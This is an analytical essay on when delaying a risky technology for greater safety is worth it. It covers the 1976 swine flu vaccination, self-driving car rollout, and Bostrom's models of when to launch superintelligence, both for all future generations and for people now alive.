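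An advisory committee recommended vaccinating the population, although one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. President Ford agreed, and the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then noticed that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and no pandemic followed.

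*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports about ten extra cases per million vaccinations in 1976, or roughly 450 people. It also reports that 3% to 10% of patients die and 20% still can't walk after six months. At those rates, the vaccine would have killed 14 to 45 people and left about 90 unable to walk for at least six months.

This doesn't prove that officials were wrong to make the vaccine. The better question is whether they should have given it to people before they saw the virus spreading. Suppose that in a pandemic, vaccinating everyone beforehand would have saved 9,000 lives, while a stockpile used after the first outbreaks would have saved 6,000. If early vaccination killed 30 people, then counting deaths alone, it would have been better than stockpiling only if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%. Waiting would have had option value, because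 a stockpile would have kept two-thirds of the benefit while letting officials see whether the virus spread. But officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. If a stockpile would have saved only 1,000 lives, early vaccination would have been better at any chance above about 0.4%.

Waiting would have taught officials about the virus but very little about the vaccine. We would expect about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, so even a trial of 10,000 people would probably have missed the risk. Sencer and Millar similarly conclude that some side effects appear only when very large numbers of people receive a vaccine. Vaccinating people in stages could have limited the harm, but a small first stage wouldn't have revealed the risk either.

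The programme also damaged trust. Before releasing the vaccine, manufacturers demanded that the government protect them from claims for side effects, which made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. The press widely reported the deaths of three elderly people who had been vaccinated at the same clinic, although investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was to blame. The halt in December applied to flu vaccines generally, so people at high risk had to wait until February to be vaccinated against A/Victoria, the ordinary flu strain, which was already spreading. It is much harder to estimate how many people later refused other vaccines because of the 1976 programme, so the figure of 450 cases may understate the full harm.

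Sencer, who ran the government's Center for Disease Control during the programme and lost his job soon after it ended, still thought that officials had been right to put protecting the public first. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he and Millar accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate. They regretted the president's prominent role because it made the programme look political and made it harder to change or stop.

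The case also complicates Tabarrok's argument about blame. The memo recommending the programme warned that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths in a pandemic. Everyone would have seen those deaths, so fear of blame gave officials a reason to act quickly, and then to stop once people fell ill after vaccination. If officials respond to visible victims, they will be too cautious about drugs whose delay kills people unnoticed, but they may be too hasty when inaction could lead to a public disaster.

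### Should we wait for nearly perfect cars?

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND published a forecast of the harm of waiting for safer self-driving cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing people to use the cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the researchers modelled 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

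Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that waiting to introduce the vehicles didn't save lives in the long term under any of the conditions studied. At best, deaths were about the same, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. The looser policy, which introduced the vehicles sooner, also did better over 15 years in nearly all conditions.

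A 10% improvement matters so much in the model mainly because cars are assumed to improve faster when more people use them. Suppose a country has 35,000 road deaths a year, about the number in the United States in 2015, and self-driving cars would do half of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,750 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 15,750. If engineers could reach 90% in ten years through private testing alone, waiting for the better cars would lead to 17,500 more deaths. But if the cars need ten years on public roads to get there, starting ten years later would lead to 157,500 more deaths over 30 years. Most of those deaths would occur because the 90% safer cars arrived ten years later.

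Crash records can help show whether driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, provided that researchers compare them with people driving on similar roads. Fatal crashes are so rare that comparing them takes a long time. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 60% chance of driving 50 million miles without one. Less serious crashes are more common and give an answer sooner, but cars that have fewer minor crashes might not reduce deaths by the same proportion.

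The assumption behind the RAND result is harder to test. If a company's crash rate falls as its cars cover more miles, this may be because the company learns from public roads, or because its engineers improve the software through simulations and private tests. To find out what early use contributed, we would need to know how quickly the cars would have improved without it.

Releasing self-driving cars early also changes who dies. A pedestrian killed by one might have survived if a person had been driving, and she never agreed to the risk.

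Her death could also turn the public against the cars. If an early scandal halved their use after they had become 90% safer, they would save 7,875 fewer lives a year. If private testing would have produced the same cars, a little over two years of this reduced use would cancel out the 17,500 lives saved by releasing them early. If the cars could improve only on public roads, the reduced use would have to last 20 years before waiting saved more lives.

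## How much delay is greater safety worth if all future generations count?

In RAND's worst case, waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars led to more than half a million extra deaths. Delay can cause a far greater loss if we count everyone who might ever live, because our descendants might one day settle other solar systems. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives, many times the number of people who have ever existed.

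Bostrom starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains ours, which has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. A century's delay in settling it would lose about 10²³ lives of a hundred years each. Since a century contains about 3 billion seconds, that is about 30 trillion lives a second. Bostrom gets a much higher figure, 10²⁹ lives a second, by supposing that people could live as simulated minds on computers. He assumes that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second.

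On an impersonal view that adds up well-being, Bostrom thinks preventing extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though these numbers seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. He reasons that extinction would eliminate the whole of this future, while a delay would eliminate only a small part of it.

### Trading time for safety

Suppose humanity has an 89% chance of surviving to settle space, and a settled future would contain the same amount of well-being every year until a fixed end a billion years from now. The expected length of that future is 890 million years. If we could raise our chance of survival to 90%, we could begin 11 million years late and still expect 890 million. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

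The number of lives at stake doesn't change how much delay greater safety is worth. If ten times as many people could live around each star, a year of delay would lose ten times as many lives, and so would extinction. Our current chance of survival matters more. If it were only 49%, raising it to 50% would be worth a delay of 20 million years, because a percentage point would be a larger share of that chance.

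Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise well-being should focus on reducing existential risk, since any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He softened this a little in a later talk, Bostrom (2014), *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, where he describes maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome as a rule of thumb. Following it would be a mistake if, for example, accepting a slightly higher risk of extinction greatly reduced the risk of a future worse than extinction.

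### Eleven million years or one?

The trade-off between delay and safety changes greatly if we discount future well-being or if waiting is dangerous. The table shows how long a delay we should accept to raise the chance of survival from 89% to 90%.

| Assumption | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| No time preference or background risk, and a billion-year future | 11 million years |
| Background risk of 1 in 870,000 a year | 9,700 years |
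| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 11 years |
| Pure time preference of 1% a year | 1.1 years |

With a pure time preference of 1% a year, a delay of d years multiplies the value of the future by exp(−0.01d). Solving 0.90 × exp(−0.01d) = 0.89 gives a break-even delay of 1.1 years. The length of the future no longer matters much, because the first 500 years contain more than 99% of its discounted value.

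Bostrom says that some discounting is compatible with his view that delay causes an enormous loss. He is right about the size of the loss, but discounting sharply reduces how much delay greater safety is worth. Even a rate of 0.1% a year cuts that delay from 11 million years to 11 years. Safety is worth millions of years of delay only if the rate is extremely close to zero.

Background extinction risk acts like a discount rate, as in Stern's figure, even for people with no time preference. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until it settles space, and none afterwards, the delay worth accepting also falls from 11 million years to 11. The longer figure therefore depends on assuming that later well-being counts in full and that humanity can wait in complete safety.

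*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. If there were no other danger, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would be worth a delay of at least 9,700 years. The shorter figures are relevant if people add to the risk, for example through nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

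### How long should we wait to launch?

These figures tell us what a given improvement in safety is worth, but safety usually improves gradually. Suppose a powerful technology would end the background risk if its launch went well and cause extinction if it went badly. If h is the yearly background risk and p(t) is the launch risk after t years of safety work, humanity's chance of surviving is:

exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

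The overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second, so the best launch date is the one that maximizes this product.

Suppose the background risk h is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the launch risk by a tenth each year, from 10% to 9%, then to 8.1%. The best wait is about 22 years, which raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to nearly 97%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about 38 years, and the chance of survival rises from 50% to about 95%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 0.9%. After that, another year of work removes less launch risk than the year adds in background risk.

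| Yearly background risk | Launch once the launch risk is | Best wait from 10% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 44 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 1.4 years | 17 years |
| 2% | 16% | None | 11 years |

If the launch risk starts at 10%, launching immediately is best once the background risk is above about 1.2% a year. If it starts at 50%, the background risk has to be above about 10.5% a year.

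Slower safety work can shorten or lengthen the best wait, depending on the initial launch risk. If safety work reduces the launch risk by only 1% of its value each year, the best wait falls from 22 years to 10 when the risk starts at 10%, because each year of waiting achieves so little. But when the risk starts at 50%, the best wait rises from 38 years to 170, because the risk takes much longer to reach a tolerable level. If safety work achieves nothing, we should launch at once even at 50%, since a constant background risk would eventually kill us anyway.

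That last result depends on the assumption that only the launch can end the background risk. If governments could get rid of their nuclear weapons instead, that would be better than accepting an even chance of extinction. Only the part of the background risk that the launch would remove counts against waiting. If the technology would only halve a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait when the launch risk starts at 10% rises to about 29 years.

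The model also shows why a government that cares only about its own survival might launch too early. Suppose it faces a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war that most of humanity would survive. It will launch when the launch risk falls to 8.7%. Humanity as a whole faces a background risk of only 0.1%, so it should wait until the launch risk falls to 0.9%.

### What the expansion of the universe costs us

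Even if there is no background risk, we lose something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of our reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for us to affect. Each year of delay puts about three of them permanently out of reach, which amounts to thousands of stars every second.

But this loss is only about one part in 5 billion a year. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of about 50 million years would put 1% out of reach. After 150 billion years, we could reach only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together. The proportions are similar for spacecraft travelling at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

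A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it increases our chance of success, the speed of our spacecraft or the quality of what we do in each galaxy by more than one part in 5 billion. Ord (2020) accordingly rejects "a grand strategy of haste" in *The precipice*. Pablo (2023) reports in an Effective Altruism Forum entry that Paul Christiano reached a similar estimate in 2013, of about one part in 10 billion a year. The entry's reasoning is that a universe that has lasted about 10 billion years is unlikely to lose its value much faster than that.

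On Ord's figures, raising our chance of survival from 89% to 90% would be worth about 55 million years of safe waiting, five times as long as in the billion-year example. The estimates differ because in the example, every year before settlement is a year of well-being lost for good. Ord counts as lost only the galaxies we can no longer reach, and assumes that the others will still have most of their resources when we arrive.

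This is reasonable if our descendants can use matter as a source of energy. Less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever become starlight, so the starlight lost before they arrive would be a tiny part of the energy available to them. They might even choose to wait after arriving, because computers can in principle do more with the same energy when the universe is colder. But if they could use only starlight, the loss would be greater, because they couldn't recover the light that escaped before they arrived.

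Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. Astronomers are less sure of this than they were. Perimeter Institute's *Hints that dark energy could vary over time excite cosmologists* explains that if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, changes over time, the expansion might slow down and even reverse. Fewer galaxies might then move beyond our reach, but if the universe collapsed, everything in it would eventually end.

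### Getting there earlier or going somewhere better

Ord calls reaching the same future sooner an advancement. An advancement can add value if history ends on a fixed date, but the gain doesn't depend on how long the future is. Increasing our chance of survival adds more value the longer the future is, because that chance multiplies the value of everything that follows. For example, raising it from 80% to 81% raises the expected value of the whole future by 1.25%.

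Suppose humanity would last a million years, mostly at a high and steady level of value. Advancing progress by a year would then do about as much good as increasing our chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks increasing our chance of survival by that much is far easier, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive can make in a year. Advancing progress could still be better if the value of civilisation reached an extremely high peak for a very short time, but that would be an unusual course for history.

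On this view, a delay can be justified by making the future better as well as by making it safer. Making every future year 1% better does as much good as raising our chance of survival by 1% of its current level. If one set of values will eventually guide humanity permanently, it could be worth waiting a long time to improve those values first, even if the wait did nothing to prevent extinction.

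But an improvement is permanent only if it wouldn't have happened later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first probably just made it happen sooner. Whether growth would have happened later anyway also affects how much risk we should take for it. The forum post *The AI Dilemma* describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people decide how long to leave AI switched on. While it is on, the economy grows unusually fast but there is a yearly risk of extinction. Switching it off ends both.

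Suppose, in a simple case, that a year of life today is worth 6 units. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of this growth adds 0.1 units to the value of every later year of a person's life. AI also carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. In the first year, the expected loss is 1% of 6 units, or 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.1, so people leave AI on. As they get richer, they have more to lose. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10 units, the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss, and they switch AI off. By then they have faced a one in three chance of extinction.

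They accept this much danger because switching AI off ends growth forever. If safer technologies would make them just as rich a century later, the gain from AI would last only a century, while extinction would also deprive them of every century after that.

### Could faster progress be safer?

So far, we have assumed that waiting makes the launch safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technological progress in general could instead make extinction more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, so moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level.

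Suppose we have to pass through a period of dangerous technologies, with a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, before better ones make us safe. If this takes 100 years, we have an 82% chance of surviving it. If we develop twice as fast, it takes 50 years and our chance rises to 90%. If we develop half as fast, our chance falls to 67%, and if we stop halfway, extinction eventually becomes certain. If advanced technology never makes us safe, extinction is certain at any speed, so moving faster can't reduce our chance of survival in this model.

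The argument works only if everything that affects the risk speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology outpaces safety measures that improve at their own pace. In their example, slow growth gives humanity a chance of surviving for ever, but fast enough growth makes catastrophe certain. It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new technology carries a fixed, one-off risk, moving faster only brings the same risks forward. If safety work can reduce those risks before each launch, moving faster makes survival less likely.

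They also argue that economic growth helps because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. A sensible government would therefore spend more on safety as its country grew richer, even if it discounted the future. The yearly risk might rise at first and later fall towards zero, so faster growth would make the safer period come sooner. This is plausible for diseases and accidents, but less so for an arms race, in which a rich state may still take risks because it fears a rival.

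We can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that developing vaccines faster and dangerous pathogens more slowly may protect us from pandemics better than changing the speed of all research. In 2014 Bostrom similarly argued that the order of inventions matters. He preferred superintelligent AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because AI could help protect us from nanotechnology but not the other way round. He still wanted AI to arrive somewhat later than it otherwise would, and found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

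### Delays that never end

A temporary delay might become permanent. A government could extend a ban until nobody remembers how to end it, or a dictator could use the ban to stay in power. A ban that kept humanity on Earth for ever would itself be an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's example, 10 billion people on one planet would be only a ten-trillionth of the population the supercluster could hold.

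We can include this danger in the launch model by adding it to the background risk. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance that the delay becomes permanent, on top of a 0.1% chance of extinction. The best wait then falls from 22 years to about 6 if the launch risk starts at 10%, and from 38 years to about 21 if it starts at 50%.

This is a strong reason to prefer delays that people can easily end, but it doesn't show that we should avoid delay altogether. Even at this higher risk, we should wait about two decades if the launch risk starts at 50%. The danger also depends on how we arrange the delay. For example, a ban that lapses every two years unless a parliament renews it is less likely to last forever than one with no end date.

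### Will the benefits last?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has questioned whether we can predict the effects of our actions on the very distant future, because later events may cancel them. For example, if we died out, another civilisation might settle the galaxies we would have settled, so our survival would make less difference to how much life they contain. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that something cancels the difference our survival would have made, whether or not we have settled space by then. The benefit then lasts 10,000 years on average, and raising our chance of survival from 89% to 90% is worth a delay of about 110 years, not 11 million.

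That is still a long time compared with most proposed delays. Unpredictability also counts at least as much against hurrying. We can be fairly sure that extinction would have lasting effects, because nobody could reverse it, but the effects of faster progress are much harder to foresee. In Bostrom's example, a secretary saves a computer science department some time by setting up a mailing list, and her main effect on the future might be that dangerous AI arrives sooner.

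The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that reducing existential risk may be worth much less than Bostrom suggests if the risk stays high. Suppose every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, and every century we survive is equally good. We would then survive four more centuries on average. Reducing this century's risk to 19% would raise the average to 4.05 centuries, a gain of only five years. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add just one century, because the risk would return in the next.

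The Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that, given current estimates of the risk, this result changes only modestly if life gets better over time. It changes enormously if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% would gain us 100 centuries instead of five years. People who think extinction is likely this century therefore need to explain why it would be so much less likely later.

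One explanation, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will pay for safety. Another, from Ord, is that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars could survive disasters that would destroy a single planet. But Ord warns that wars and harmful ideologies could spread between settlements for as long as they remain in contact, which could be about 150 billion years for neighbouring groups of galaxies.

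## How much delay is greater safety worth if only people now alive count?

If only people now alive count, extinction is bad because it kills everyone on Earth, but almost all of us will die within a century anyway. Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. He finds much shorter waits than we get by counting future generations. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1%, humanity as a whole should wait about 38 years, while his basic model gives about nine years for people now alive.

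### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if the launch goes well, the AI will develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live another 1,400 years on average.

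If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 years if x is below about 97%. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise average life expectancy to 140 years.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative, since AI might also prevent accidents or allow human minds to run on computers. But he also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which one commenter on his paper questioned. If only a tenth of humanity got it, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. People who expected to be in the other nine tenths would gain no extra years, so they would have no reason of this kind to accept any risk.

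### When to stop waiting

In practice, we can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

- m0 is each person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r is −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the remaining launch risk that safety work removes each year.

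Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45%, which makes everyone still alive five percentage points more likely to survive the launch. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a roughly even chance of a very long life. That is a loss of about 1.25 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile. When the risk is down to 19%, another year would remove about two points of risk, but deaths during the wait would reduce the chance of a very long life by about as much, so it is time to launch. The m1 in the formula accounts for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait, which hardly matters compared with 1,400 years.

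The table applies the formula to a launch risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch once the risk is | Best wait | Life expectancy with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | 700 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,230 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

Very fast progress on safety favours a short wait because the work is soon done. As in the model for humanity as a whole, slow progress can mean no wait or a very long one, depending on the initial risk. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years, which one of Bostrom's tables misprints as 14.

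Even after the best wait, the chance of disaster can be large. At 10% progress, about 21% of people now alive would die before the launch, and the survivors would then face a 19% chance of dying in it. Someone alive today would have about a 64% chance of reaching the long life on offer, compared with 50% with an immediate launch.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted for as much as one next year. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the 40 years people already expect count as about 18, and the 1,400 years they would expect after a successful launch count as about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

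Impatient people should therefore wait longer. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year, impatience raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. The change is far greater when progress is slow. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, someone with no time preference should launch at once, while someone with a 3% time preference should wait 29 years. Time preference made long delays harder to justify when we counted all future generations. It has the opposite effect here because a failed launch would take away the next few decades of people's lives, which an impatient person values most.

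The effect of time preference reverses again if superintelligence would also make life much better. Suppose each year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it. Someone with no time preference should then wait 9.2 years, but someone with a 3% time preference should wait only 6.7, because she is impatient for the better life to start. Bostrom points out that the promise of a better life can shorten the wait only to a certain point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, someone with a 3% time preference should still wait about 3.6 years, because she can enjoy that life only if she survives the launch.

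Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by raising a person's expected years, after adjusting them for quality and time preference, to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling a person's remaining life then makes it about 67% more valuable, and they should accept the coin toss only if it offers at least 2.55 times as many years. This adjustment lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

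Even with much stronger caution, the highest acceptable risk would remain high in the choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who would accept the coin toss only if it multiplied her remaining years by ten should still accept a 66% risk of death for 1,400 years, if she had no time preference and expected life to be no better after the launch. A modest time preference lowers the acceptable risk more than this added caution does, which is odd, since caution seems a much better reason than impatience to avoid a gamble with everyone's life.

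### Do 2.5% of us die each year?

Bostrom sets the yearly chance of death at 2.5% because someone who faced that chance every year would live for another 40 years on average. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of a population of 8 billion. The two figures differ because real deaths come mostly in old age, while the model applies the same chance of death every year. The model therefore overstates the risk of dying in the first few years of waiting by a factor of about three.

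The following calculations are not in his paper. If we put 0.8% into his formula and keep safety progress at 10% a year, we should launch when the risk reaches about 6% rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes more than 19 years to fall that far.

But a wait of 9.4 years is too short, because the people now alive are getting older and their death rate will rise. Suppose it starts at 0.8% and grows by 3.5% a year, which keeps their average remaining life at about 40 years. The best wait is then about 15 years, and the risk at launch is about 11%. Launching after 9.4 years would be only slightly worse by the model's own standard, reducing their life expectancy by about 3%, but it would nearly double the chance that everyone dies in the launch. Anyone who cares about more than their own life expectancy may mind that a great deal.

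The rising death rate also creates a conflict between generations. In 15 years, many of today's old people will be dead, and the population will include children who don't exist today. If officials then repeated the calculation for everyone alive, the yearly death rate might still be about 0.8%, and they would want to wait another four or five years. The answer under the narrow person-affecting view changes over time because the group of people it covers changes. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a new cohort of decision-makers might have its own reasons for delay each time the date arrives.

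### A short pause at the end

Safety work may be much more productive once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the time it takes to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence) from any pause between having a working system and releasing it widely. In his examples, safety work removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then 25% a year for another year, and 5% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk almost in half, for instance from 50% to 26%. Five more years would lower it only to 20%.

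This makes short pauses attractive. If AGI is already available and carries a 50% risk, the best pause in this example is 1.3 years, rising to 6.3 years if the risk is 80%. These figures assume a 3% time preference, life twice as good after the launch and the moderate caution described above.

If people can also speed up the work before AGI, doing so is often best in the model. Suppose AGI is five years away, the launch risk is 50%, and ordinary safety work removes 5% of that risk each year. The best plan would be to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

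The advice depends on his guess that safety work will suddenly speed up. He has good reasons for it, since researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work, but he doesn't measure the rates. If the most important problems need ten years of basic research, having the finished system early might save little time. His model also treats the launch as the moment of danger. If a system could cause a catastrophe while researchers are still studying it, the early part of the plan would be much riskier.

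The world could be more dangerous in other ways while AGI is almost finished, for example because people use weaker systems to make biological weapons. When Bostrom doubles the yearly death rate during the pause, one pause of 4.1 years shrinks to 1.3 years. If doctors had meanwhile found a way to stop ageing, it could make sense to wait much longer.

### Learning how dangerous the system is

In another model, nobody knows how risky the system is when it first becomes available. Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible risk levels between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of causing catastrophe.

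Even one such test, run before any safety work, would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, and raise it to about 80% if the system failed. But it would take many tests to distinguish a moderately dangerous system from a safer one, because a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time.

With tests, the best plan is to choose the launch date based on the results instead of fixing it in advance. In one scenario, the best fixed date is 3.9 years after AGI becomes available. With tests, people wait 1.4 years on average if the true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In another scenario, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people can stop waiting when a system keeps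 passing. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the average risk at launch with testing is still between 4% and 21%.

### Old and young

The best date also varies from person to person. If safety progress is 10% a year and the risk starts at 50%, the best wait under the basic formula is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and about 13 years for someone with 60. A healthy 20-year-old should wait longer still, because she is very unlikely to die in the next decade.

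Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for a safer attempt. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

The argument is less clear if we think the worse off are those who have had the least life. A 90-year-old has already had many years that a child would lose in a failed launch. Bostrom replies with the example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated. There is only one dose of the treatment, which would let either of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the younger patient has a stronger claim to it just from having lived less so far. He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives,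 which would be the same for both patients.

His example supports that preference but doesn't settle the dispute about the launch. The two patients would live equally long without the treatment, but a child killed in the launch would have a far shorter life than the 90-year-old. Priority to the worse off gives us a reason to protect the child if we compare how people's lives would go after a failure, but a reason to hurry for those who will die soonest if we compare how their lives would go without superintelligence.

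Another view is that people benefit little from living beyond about 70. This would favour a longer wait, because it makes extending life less valuable and means that the young have most to lose. Bostrom thinks the view is attractive mainly because old age now involves illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. If even they value their time so highly, people restored to youthful health probably would too.

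People also care about each other, so an old woman might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want to hurry it for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Longer lives or greater wealth?

In the earlier example from Charles Jones's model, people ran AI for 40 years to get richer and accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. That example assumed an η of 1, so each doubling of consumption did them as much good as the last.

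If η is 2, each doubling of consumption does half as much good as the one before. With the same 10% growth and 1% yearly risk, people should switch AI off after about four and a half years, having faced only about a 4% chance of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best time to stop in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He adds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also helps them live longer.

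We can see why by turning the example into a single gamble. A year of life today was worth 6 units, and with an η of 2, even unlimited wealth could raise this only to 7. People should therefore accept at most a 14% risk of death to become infinitely rich. If the AI also doubled their remaining years, the limit would rise to 57%. If it made their lives 35 times as long, as Bostrom assumes, the limit would be about 98%.

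The case for taking great risks depends on superintelligence defeating ageing, and on people valuing the extra centuries almost as much as the years they already expect. Someone who thinks AI will mainly bring better products and higher incomes has little reason to accept a high chance of extinction, even if she cares only about people now alive. Bostrom's timing formula would also give a much longer wait if the benefit were only 20 extra years of life. With 10% safety progress and an initial risk of 50%, the wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 19.5.

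### Is it reasonable to count only people now alive?

Bostrom posted his paper on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, attacked its main premise. Habryka compares the narrow person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others he kills to avoid it. He also argues that if earlier generations had accepted this reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

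Under the simple model, a generation with 40 years left should accept any now-or-never gamble that offers more than a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. If people in 1900 had faced and accepted such a gamble, most likely none of us would exist. A defender of the narrow view can reply that nobody would have been worse off for not existing, but the same reply made the view hard to accept in the case of the laboratory that closed for 200 years.

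Another commenter objects to calling the view selfish, because some people who devote much of their lives to helping others hold it. They think altruism means helping people who exist. The objection is fair, since someone who would risk her own life to save strangers might sincerely believe that she owes nothing to people who will never be born. But it doesn't answer Habryka's point about earlier generations, which applies to altruists as well.

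Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, perhaps with some votes in a "moral parliament", and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also claims governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for people now alive than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors.

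Habryka accepts that people care less about future generations, but he thinks caring less is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He expects that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. This case is a good test because humanity dies out without anyone being killed, and it suggests that most people reject the narrow view, at least in its pure form.

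The strongest supporter of Bostrom's approach in the discussion argues that ordinary people's choices show they put the living first. People have fewer children than they used to, and political debates are mostly about people now alive. He cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. He also thinks that giving full weight to more than 10²³ possible people makes the billions now alive almost irrelevant, which he finds appalling.

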